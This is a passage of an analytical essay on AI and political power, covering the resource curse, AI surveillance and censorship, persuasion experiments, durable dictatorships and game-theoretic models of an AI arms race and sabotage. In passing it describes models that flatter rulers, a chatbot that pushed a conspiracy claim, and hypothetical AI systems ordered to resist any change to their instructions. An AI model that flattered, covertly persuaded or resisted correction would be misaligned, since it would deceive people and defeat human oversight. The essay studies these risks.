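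Outcomes also vary widely around the average. *The Intelligence Curse* cites Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. Both earned a little over $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

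Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. This supports the general theory but is bad news for people under an AI-rich autocrat. If Omanis got hospitals because their sultan feared an uprising, a ruler with no such fear could choose not to pay for them. The essays add that a frightened ruler can always return to repression once the danger has passed.

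Norway is the best-known exception. Its state fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. The country had been a stable democracy since it became independent in 1905, and it had honest officials, working courts and a critical press decades before the oil money arrived. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already quite democratic did not.

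So institutions built before a windfall seem to protect people from it. This is encouraging for the United States and other democracies where much of the AI income will arrive first. But Norway's government never stopped needing its citizens. They still staff the army and the ministries, and much of the other 70 per cent of government revenue comes from their work and spending. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a large income from a resource, but not whether one would survive if hardly anyone's work mattered.

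AI also differs from oil because oil will run out or lose its value. That is partly why Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries and, as the essays note, has changed some of its treatment of women. A state that lives off AI would have less reason to prepare for a time when it needs its people again.

### Whether rights can outlast usefulness

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, responds to this kind of argument by saying that law, rights and democracy do not simply follow from who owns capital. Present societies offer some support for this. Pensioners produce little for the market, yet in many rich countries they are among the most powerful groups of voters, and governments spend a large part of their budgets on them. People who can't work because of a disability also keep the vote.

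Ownership also depends on law. A company owns a data centre because courts recognise its title and police will remove anyone who tries to take it. If voters control the legislature and the state obeys it, voters can tax the company no matter how little they produce themselves, and could use the money to pay for a basic income or a public fund.

That reply is strongest while the state still obeys the voters, which the pessimists expect to change. Pensioners live among relatives who work, and most workers hope to be pensioners one day, so a government that abolished pensions would anger people whose labour it needs. A population without economic value would have no such allies. It would have only its votes, which matter only if officials, soldiers or the AI systems that replace them respect the result.

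*The Intelligence Curse* accepts that cultures and institutions are very slow to change and that an incentive doesn't guarantee an outcome. The disagreement is therefore partly about speed. If AI replaced most work in ten years, the people in charge would still have grown up believing in elections, and most of them would probably defend the system. It is much harder to say what their grandchildren would do after fifty years in which respecting voters cost money and brought the state no material benefit. Krier's reply is a good reason to reject the idea that democracy must collapse when wages do, but it doesn't identify anything that would keep democracy going indefinitely.

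### Surveillance and protest

Citizens of a dictatorship can't vote their rulers out, so the threat of unrest matters more. The best evidence that AI reduces this threat comes from Chinese facial-recognition systems of the 2010s. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of unrest across China with contracts for public-security AI. Places that experienced unrest bought more facial-recognition software, mostly in the following quarter, and more high-resolution cameras.

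Officials buy the software where they expect trouble, which makes it hard to tell whether it works. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people come out to protest. Weather that usually brought unrest had a smaller effect in places that already had more public-security AI. AI that local governments had bought for other purposes did not reduce the effect, which suggests that the surveillance itself was responsible. Police forces that bought more public-security AI went on to hire fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

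The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of winning its first contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm was producing about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary customers. Repression and innovation could therefore support each other. But Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same economists, covers 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the seller in 250 of them and the United States in 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to get worse at the same time. In a 2024 Taipei Times article, the economists explain that they think both the purchases and the decline result from a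 government trying to tighten its control, rather than AI causing the decline. They also found suggestive evidence that heavy buyers were less likely to become mature democracies later.

Demand has kept growing. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a March 2026 study that found 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. This spending shows that the governments, or the companies selling to them, believe in the technology, but not that it works.

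AI surveillance hasn't always prevented mass protest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code after the protests of 2022. Many women kept defying the code, and in January 2026 millions of people demonstrated in all 31 provinces. The government survived by having its forces and foreign militias shoot protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Identifying people with cameras didn't stop them, so the regime still depended on armed men who were willing to kill. Autonomous weapons would remove that dependence, so they may matter more to a dictator than better surveillance.

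### What a dictator can't find out

When people fear their ruler, they praise the government in public and officials report good harvests whatever the truth, so the ruler can't tell real support from pretence. This problem is usually called the dictator's dilemma, a name that *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) traces to the economist Ronald Wintrobe. A ruler who can't see discontent may act too late, or may waste money buying the loyalty of people who were never a threat.

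AI can read everything and doesn't fear the ruler, but it may not solve this problem. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression spoils the data the AI learns from, because people who expect punishment censor themselves or write in code, leaving few examples of real dissent. Yang tested this with 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). The paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that the AI became less accurate at censorship as earlier censorship and repression increased.

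Law (2026) explains in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that the gap is hard to fill because posts from freer foreign networks use different slang and foreign workers don't know the puns. So Chinese platforms still have people judge the doubtful cases. The blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in November 2022 had no words for a filter to detect. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, hopes the cost of all this will eventually strain the system. One Taiwanese estimate put China's spending on domestic security in 2019 at 1,332 billion yuan, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion.

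Anastasopoulos and Lian make a statistical argument that holds even when the data is good. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime and a system classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. In a city of a million, it finds 99 of the 100 real opponents but also flags 9,999 innocent people, so about 99 per cent of its alarms are false. The police create thousands of new enemies if they act on every alarm, but miss real opponents if they raise the threshold. Anastasopoulos and Lian think China alternates between the two errors. During the pandemic, a phone app gave people a red, yellow or green code that determined whether they could travel. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them from protesting about lost savings. Later that year, after protests in several cities, Beijing abandoned most of its pandemic controls within weeks.

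Their conclusion that no amount of computing power can remove the problem seems too strong. If a second, independent check is also 99 per cent accurate, the number of innocent people flagged falls from 9,999 to about 100, while the system still finds 98 of the 100 opponents. Human police could never investigate 10,000 people properly, but AI investigators might do it in an afternoon. In practice the two checks would share some errors, because people who hide their views from one will often hide them from the other. But a ruthless government may not care much about punishing the innocent, particularly if it no longer needs their work.

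Yang's evidence may soon be out of date too. A model trained on labelled examples of forbidden posts will miss a new pun, but a more general model might infer what a blank sheet of paper means at a protest without being given examples. Chatbot conversations could also become a new source of information for rulers, since many people tell chatbots things they wouldn't say in public. A government that could read those conversations would learn a lot until people found out and became more careful.

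*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) warns of a different failure, in which a ruler can still give orders but no longer knows what is true. In a famous story from China's Qin dynasty, this happened to an emperor when a powerful chancellor brought a deer to court and called it a horse, and frightened officials agreed. The paper argues that AI could mislead rulers too, because developers often train models on human ratings, which can teach a model to please people. This is a real weakness of current systems. However, an AI that reliably did what a ruler intended would tell the truth to any ruler who sincerely wanted it. It would still only have the information people had let it see, and some rulers would prefer flattery.

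The information problem therefore probably limits AI-assisted dictators today, but less so as AI improves. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Rory Truex interviews Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, who study Chinese censorship. They decline to predict whether governments or citizens will gain. Roberts expects a game of cat and mouse, in which citizens use AI too. Both sides also used the printing press and social media, but the government's side was then always made up of people, some of whom sympathised with the citizens.

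### Changing what people believe

A ruler who could change people's opinions would need less surveillance and less force. AI is good at persuading people who agree to talk to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something neutral, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, but AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did.

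The advantage came mainly from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, debaters who had practised against it did as well as the AI. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a study with 19,145 participants, also found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

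In all of these studies, people took part in an arranged conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot secretly tries to influence people who are using it for other things. They built a chatbot service, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

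| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. One reason is that 40 per cent of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned the policy. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, their average change would be only about 0.06 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so it might also have shrunk with time. In a related test, where they paid people to discuss social media with a biased chatbot, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations within three weeks.

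Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could change many minds only by persuading people openly, which would be easier to regulate and would drive customers away. This is convincing for a company in a competitive market. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, and users noticed at once.

A state has more options, such as blocking rival chatbots or requiring students, soldiers or benefit claimants to sit through an openly persuasive conversation every week. It can also influence what people talk about. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had encountered the argument, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story to users' daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Three weeks later, 60 per cent had encountered it. A government that controlled both the news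 and the chatbot could do this all the time.

The experiment also tested only the effect of adding arguments, whereas a state can also remove information. Pan told Truex that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, deleted an entire conversation about visiting the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up. If people never learn about a massacre, the state doesn't have to persuade them not to be angry about it. So the experiments give good reason to doubt that a hidden bias in one popular chatbot could take control of public opinion in a democracy, but they are weak evidence about a country where every chatbot, newspaper and school follows the same instructions for thirty years. People there might still learn to tell the chatbot what they were expected to say, which would bring back the ruler's information problem.

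### Whether a dictatorship could last indefinitely

Dictatorships already last longer than they used to. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright estimate that the typical one lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since, according to Democracy Digest. They link the increase to digital tools, but it began well before governments had useful AI, and other causes, such as a decline in short-lived military governments, may explain part of it.

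If dictatorships last 25 years on average, and the risk of collapse is the same every year, a dictatorship has a 4 per cent chance of ending in any given year and less than a 2 per cent chance of surviving for a century. If AI cut the yearly risk of collapse to a tenth of that, the chance of surviving a century would rise to 67 per cent, but the chance of surviving a thousand years would still be under 2 per cent. To be permanent, a dictatorship would have to prevent almost all the ways in which dictatorships end.

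Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom Truex quotes, warns that autocracies could be extremely difficult to overthrow once they no longer need people to carry out their orders. Generals and ministers would also find it harder to revolt if their staff were AI systems that reported to the ruler. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* suggests that tools of control may themselves create discontent. Discontent matters much less, though, if people can't act on it.

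Succession is a harder problem. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian systems have tended to soften when a leader dies and less committed people take over, as happened after Stalin and Mao. Rulers appear interested in postponing their own deaths. In September 2025, as Law recounts, a microphone caught Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Much better medicine might keep a dictator in office for a very long time, though it wouldn't prevent accidents or assassination.

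AI could also keep a dead ruler's policies in force. A ruler who leaves loyal AI systems to an heir still has the problem of succession, because the heir may want something different, and several people may claim to be the heir. The ruler could instead order the systems to follow fixed instructions forever and refuse any attempt to change them. By copying themselves and checking each other's copies for changes, the systems might keep the instructions the same for as long as the machines had power and spare parts, which no human institution has ever been able to do.

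Fixed instructions would have their own weaknesses, because the ruler couldn't foresee every situation. A system that interpreted the instructions too literally might ruin the country, and one with more freedom to interpret them might drift from what the ruler wanted. Most rulers would also hesitate to build something nobody could correct, since they would have to live under it themselves. But this hesitation offers only limited protection, because a ruler near death has less to fear from a mistake.

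Foreign countries are the hardest threat for such a regime to remove. A dictatorship that froze its society could fall behind more inventive neighbours, and its people could compare their lives with those abroad. The Soviet Union faced both problems. A dictatorship that wanted to last would therefore have to keep up with its rivals, reach a settlement with them, or make sure it had no rivals.

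## How competition over AI could lead to war

A country that is falling behind in AI might attack its rival while it still has a chance of winning. Leaders have gone to war for similar reasons before, but many others have watched a rival grow stronger and kept the peace. A simple bargaining model helps explain the difference.

### Why a peaceful deal usually exists

Even the winner of a war loses lives and money, so if two countries knew how a war would end, both would do better to agree on that result in advance. The political scientist James Fearon starts from this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argues that an explanation of war must show why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred, and not just that a leader expected to gain from fighting.

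Suppose two countries disagree over how to divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

More generally, suppose country A would win with probability *p*, and that war would cost A an amount *a* and its rival an amount *b*, measured as shares of the prize. Both countries prefer peace if A's share is between

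*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It exists as long as war causes losses, the countries can divide what they are disputing, and neither leader likes gambling for its own sake.

A shift in power changes which deals both sides would prefer to war, but such deals still exist. If A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 per cent, A can demand between $60 and $100 instead of between $30 and $70. So a country that gains power through AI could in principle get a better deal without a war. Even if only one country can be far ahead in AI, countries could still share access to the technology or the profits from it. Fearon thinks side payments like these make most disputes divisible in principle, so war needs another explanation.

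### Hidden strength

Now suppose each country is certain that it would win. Each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both of them that much. At least one of them is wrong, but talking may not correct the mistake, because a country gets a better deal by looking stronger than it is, so its rival has reason to doubt what it says about its strength.

Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. The Japanese government couldn't easily correct them. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared for the attack.

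AI is likely to make this problem worse. Spy satellites can count missile silos, but they can't measure the abilities of a model that a company uses only internally. A country also can't reveal its best cyber weapons to prove its strength, because a hidden way into an enemy's computers stops working soon after the enemy learns about it. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to win.

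### The commitment problem

War can also break out between countries that agree completely about how strong each of them is, because nobody can make a rising country keep its promises later. Ruling elites face a similar commitment problem when they offer concessions to a crowd.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is at stake this year and another worth 1 next year. The declining country has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war now, and victory would bring it both prizes. If the war does it 0.1 worth of damage, win or lose, the expected value of attacking is 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1.

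To prevent the attack, the rising country can offer at most all of this year's prize. Next year it will offer only as much as the declining country could then get by fighting. If the declining country's chance of winning falls to 10 per cent by then, fighting will be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Peace is therefore worth 1.0 in total, and the declining country attacks now. If its chance falls only to 30 per cent, it can expect another 0.2 next year, so peace is worth 1.2 and it doesn't attack.

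| Cost of war | Chance of winning next year | Value of attacking now | Value of peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.1 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.1 | 30% | 1.1 | 1.2 | Peace |
| 2 | 10% | −0.8 | 1.0 | Peace |
| 2 | 30% | −0.8 | 1.0 | Peace |

In the first row, both countries would rather make a deal that gave the declining country 0.6 of the prize each year than fight. The declining country would get 1.2 in total, which is more than it could expect from the war. The rising country would keep 0.8, as much as it could expect from the war before subtracting the losses from fighting. But the rising country could stop sharing next year, and the declining country would have no good way to respond.

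Fearon points out that the declining country in this example fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an invasion by its rival. A government might therefore attack a rival's AI programme even if the rival had no plans for conquest and everyone knew it. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, one that a country starts because it expects to be weaker later.

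The last two rows show the effect nuclear weapons might have. If war costs 2, the declining country wouldn't attack even if it were sure to win, because the two prizes are together worth 2 and subtracting the cost leaves zero. A 10 per cent chance of retaliation costing 20 has the same expected cost.

A big advantage from striking first can also lead to war. In the $100 example, if whoever attacks by surprise wins 75 per cent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $55 to either country after subtracting the cost of war, and no split can give both that much. Fearon compares the countries to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. He thinks real advantages are rarely so large, and that smaller ones mostly make other disputes harder to settle. In July 1914, for example, European leaders believed strongly in striking first, but they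 had lived at peace with the same weapons until then.

AI could shift power much faster than ordinary economic growth does, particularly if a software feedback loop widened a small lead within months. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI could also help solve the problem by allowing countries to make binding commitments, though no one has yet built a system that a worried government would trust to hold its rival to a promise.

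### Whether AI undoes nuclear deterrence

If both sides keep nuclear weapons that they can use after an attack, war would still be extremely destructive. The weaker side would also keep a lot of bargaining power no matter how far it falls behind, so it would have less reason to attack early. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether AI could make one country's nuclear weapons useless.

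Fearon thinks that even enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't allow the United States or China to conquer the other, because both have nuclear weapons. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, an American research institute that works on defence policy. He writes that the main effect of nuclear weapons is to let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion.

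To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Destroying them would mean finding and hitting every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead in an operation that nobody could rehearse realistically. If the enemy had 200 launchers and each attack had a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying them all would be only 13 per cent. Decoys could lower that chance further.

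Missile defence has a different weakness, because nuclear bombs don't have to arrive by missile. A country could smuggle them in, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them by sea. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances without a crew, seemingly in part because it worried about American missile defence.

The 13 per cent figure is correct only if the attacks succeed or fail independently. If all the launchers share software, a cyberattack exploiting a single flaw might disable them together, which thousands of missiles couldn't do. Fearon replies that countries can disconnect these systems from outside networks more thoroughly and protect the remaining links with strong encryption and tables of random codes on paper. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 are a reason not to rely on encryption alone, but paper codes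 would still work because they don't depend on a mathematical problem being hard. Jamming communications would also have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash a country's leaders, but regards such powers as fanciful. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and compare people who speculate about superintelligent weapons to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their warning against certainty is fair, but a government that takes every imaginable power seriously has no way to choose between policies, so Fearon looks for limits on what AI could do. Some events depend on information that no computer has, and somebody still has to build, install and operate any new weapon.

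The argument also applies mainly when a country's survival is at stake. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more. A nuclear power might not risk much for a distant ally or a disputed island, so AI that improved ordinary weapons could still decide who controls such places. Fearon mentions that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI will usually favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can see them.

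His case is persuasive as long as nuclear states have time to adapt. New submarines and hiding places take years to build, but AI that finds submarines in sensor data might improve in months. In the meantime, leaders would have to decide whether their weapons were still safe from attack, probably without good evidence.

### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, rather than on what it can actually do. In the two-year example, a government would attack if it believed its chance would fall to 10 per cent, even if the true figure were 30. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, warns in his paper for RAND that a state could feel compelled to strike if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. The balance in AI might change within weeks, whereas the superpowers had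 decades to develop the hotlines, treaties and habits that helped keep the Cold War stable.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which policy experts advised an imaginary American president. In the scenario, China began a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. Later, an American company that believed it had reached AGI asked the government for help. Participants who thought reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The exercise gives some evidence of how beliefs shape advice, but weaker evidence of what a president would do, because the participants didn't have to face the consequences of a war.

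Most leaders would probably hold back from war. Mueller observes that they usually avoid risks they recognise as large, and that the harm from a war between great powers is obvious. China might also prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American companies pay for the discoveries and then applying them more effectively. It would then want to spy on American laboratories and would gain little from destroying them.

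Rendall and colleagues add that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States risked nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a preventive attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at high speed. Politicians' scepticism also becomes less likely to prevent an attack as AI achieves more.

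Mueller advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate what AI can do for its armed forces. Governments have limited control over such exaggeration, because AI companies attract investment by promising a technology that will change everything.

A war might even begin without anyone deciding to start it. Brundage describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other too quickly for people to intervene. This could happen even if the AI does what its controllers intend. Each commander might sensibly order a system to return fire at once, and the combination could still be disastrous. Mueller thinks history gives strong evidence that wars don't start by accident, but leaders in the wars behind that evidence had time to stop and think, which automation could take away.

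### Whether a faster race would be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that reaching AGI quickly could make the world more stable, because uncertainty about a rival's strength can cause war. In her view, the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows how close anyone is to reaching it. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while still learning to live with nuclear weapons.

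Kreps also expects AGI to help governments understand each other. It could simulate how a rival would react to a blockade, or trace the effects of sanctions. If several governments used similar assumptions and formats for these simulations, their forecasts might converge even if their aims still differed.

Kreps's argument assumes that outsiders can see test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress, though governments and companies wouldn't have to publish their models. She accepts that a state that discloses such things could lose out to one that doesn't. A race gives everyone more reason to be secretive, and Brundage argues that it also leads companies to neglect safety and security. He notes that the time developers spent testing new models had fallen from months to days or weeks. Elsewhere in the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel"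 of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

In terms of the bargaining model, Kreps's proposal addresses hidden strength but not the commitment problem. A faster race could shorten the period of confusion, but it could also make the coming shift in power larger and more sudden. If both countries could see that one would be helpless in six months, the weaker one would have more reason to attack. Her proposal is therefore most convincing if the leading countries reach AGI at about the same time.

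She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Given the progress METR has measured since then, the ambiguous period may be much shorter than that, even if no one decides to speed up.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that can't catch up could try to slow the leader down without starting a full war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that this threat could keep the peace. They named the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

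IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the argument that great powers will use force to stop a rival that is about to build superintelligence alone, because they will fear for their survival. They might begin with cyberattacks on data centres and go as far as bombing the chips and power supplies that frontier training needs. On this view, if every government expects such a response, none can gain by rushing for a monopoly.

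Sabotage could work just by delaying a rival's programme. If the leader is three months ahead, an attack that delays it by six months would put it three months behind. But the victim could respond in kind, and if both sides lost six months, the leader would still be ahead and both would be poorer and more hostile.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage to the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies would also struggle to tell how close a rival was, and there is no agreement on how much progress should trigger an attack. The essay concludes that the arrangement could make conflict more likely.

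One reply is that covert sabotage needs far less force than bombing. An intruder who quietly corrupted a training run might waste months of the victim's work, and the victim might blame its own engineers. But secrecy weakens deterrence, because a government can't be deterred by attacks it doesn't know about, while an open attack sends a clear warning but invites retaliation.

Governments could also announce a threshold, such as a training run above a certain size. Mueller warns that if the red line is precise, an opponent knows exactly how far it can safely go, while a vague one may deter more but is easier to misunderstand. He also discusses the original proposal's idea that a country could deliberately leave its AI facilities open to attack to reassure its rivals. That would be hard to arrange in the United States, where many private companies own the facilities and have copies of what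 matters in several places. It would also mean giving up defences against terrorists and criminals.

The threat of sabotage may also stop working, because the leader's AI could become good enough to defend its networks against any intruder. Rivals who expected this would want to attack before that happened, which is the commitment problem again. MAIM is more convincing as a prediction of what frightened governments might try than as a plan for lasting peace.

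### Games of mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, June 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the simplest game, each chooses once whether to cooperate or sabotage the other. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but both choose sabotage. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

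Root then makes the game more realistic by allowing that a breakthrough might bring a "wonder weapon", that the players might meet repeatedly, and that either might strike first. Each change makes competition stronger. The effect of repetition is surprising, because players who meet again can usually punish bad behaviour, which helps them cooperate. One explanation, suggested by Fearon's gunslingers, is that a player who may not survive the first betrayal can't count on punishing it later.

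A danger that both players share could change the outcome. When Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous capabilities to others, cooperation can become possible.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose each country gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets −1. Each country that sabotages also creates a shared danger, which lowers both countries' payoffs by the amount in the first column.

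| Shared cost of each country's sabotage | If the rival cooperates | If the rival sabotages | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperate 3, sabotage 4 | Cooperate −1, sabotage 1 | Always sabotage |
| 1.5 | Cooperate 3, sabotage 2.5 | Cooperate −2.5, sabotage −2 | Do what the rival does |
| 3 | Cooperate 3, sabotage 1 | Cooperate −4, sabotage −5 | Always cooperate |

In the middle row, each country wants to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Fearon doubts that two states would fail to cooperate in such a game, because they could talk to each other. That may be too optimistic for AI, because a government can promise restraint and secretly continue development. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, also rejects the usual description of the race as a prisoner's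 dilemma.

In a separate mathematical model by RAND researchers, a country's decision to speed up depends on how it weighs the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived dangers. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even if a catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat as worse.

This argument seems to have a limit. If being the only victim were worth −10 instead of −1, a country in the bottom row would sabotage a rival that sabotaged it, but it would still prefer to cooperate with a rival that cooperated. Fear of defeat leads to a race only when combined with distrust, so a reliable way to check what the other side is doing could do a lot to prevent one.

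Reliable AI might make it harder for countries to cooperate. If every system did what its controllers intended, countries would no longer share the danger of losing control of AI. They would still share the dangers of terrorism and war, but a government that expected to win might find those dangers easier to accept.

### The case for racing

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects arguments that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all others. On this view, a software feedback loop and new weapons would turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage, which the leading country could use to shut down everyone else's projects. If that is right, a democracy that holds back may leave the future to an autocracy.

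Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in 2024. He argued that a lead of a few months could be decisive and, like MacAskill, that a country far enough ahead could slow down for safety and still stay ahead. In his scenario, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and not interfere in China's affairs if China accepted limits on the technology. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has expressed a similar hope that democracies could turn their lead into an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of their strong position at the end of the Cold War.

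The argument is strongest if China would race regardless of what the United States did. In that case, American restraint wouldn't prevent superintelligence and would only change who built it first. The argument is also stronger if a lead can become permanent, because a country that came second would get no other chance.

### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues replied in October 2026 that a race has three dangers: the United States could lose, the race could cause a war, and people could lose control of the AI. If AI reliably does what its controllers intend, the third danger disappears but the other two remain.

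Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China waiting while the United States builds superintelligence. Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm it with tolerable losses. The bargaining model suggests that this is the worst time to make an offer, because China would have the most reason to attack just before the United States became unbeatable, and an American promise not to interfere would be hardest to believe just afterwards. A deal made earlier, while each country could still hurt the other, would be easier to enforce.

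An American victory might not protect democracy either, because whoever controlled the winning system could use it to seize power at home. A race gives a president good excuses for secrecy and for bringing AI companies under government control, and both are early steps in several of the coup scenarios.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they cite research that traces claims of a race mostly to American sources, including technology companies that stand to benefit from them. The United States has also repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. But China might start racing if it believed that the United States already was.

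This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a government racing in secret would say much the same in public as one that wasn't racing. American secrecy has probably also grown since the paper appeared, given reports in December that officials feared Chinese theft of AI research and had intervened over unreleased models. Still, the doubt about whether China is racing matters a great deal, because the argument for racing holds only if the rival can't be persuaded to slow down. If China's plans depend on what the United States does, an American decision to race could lead China to race too.

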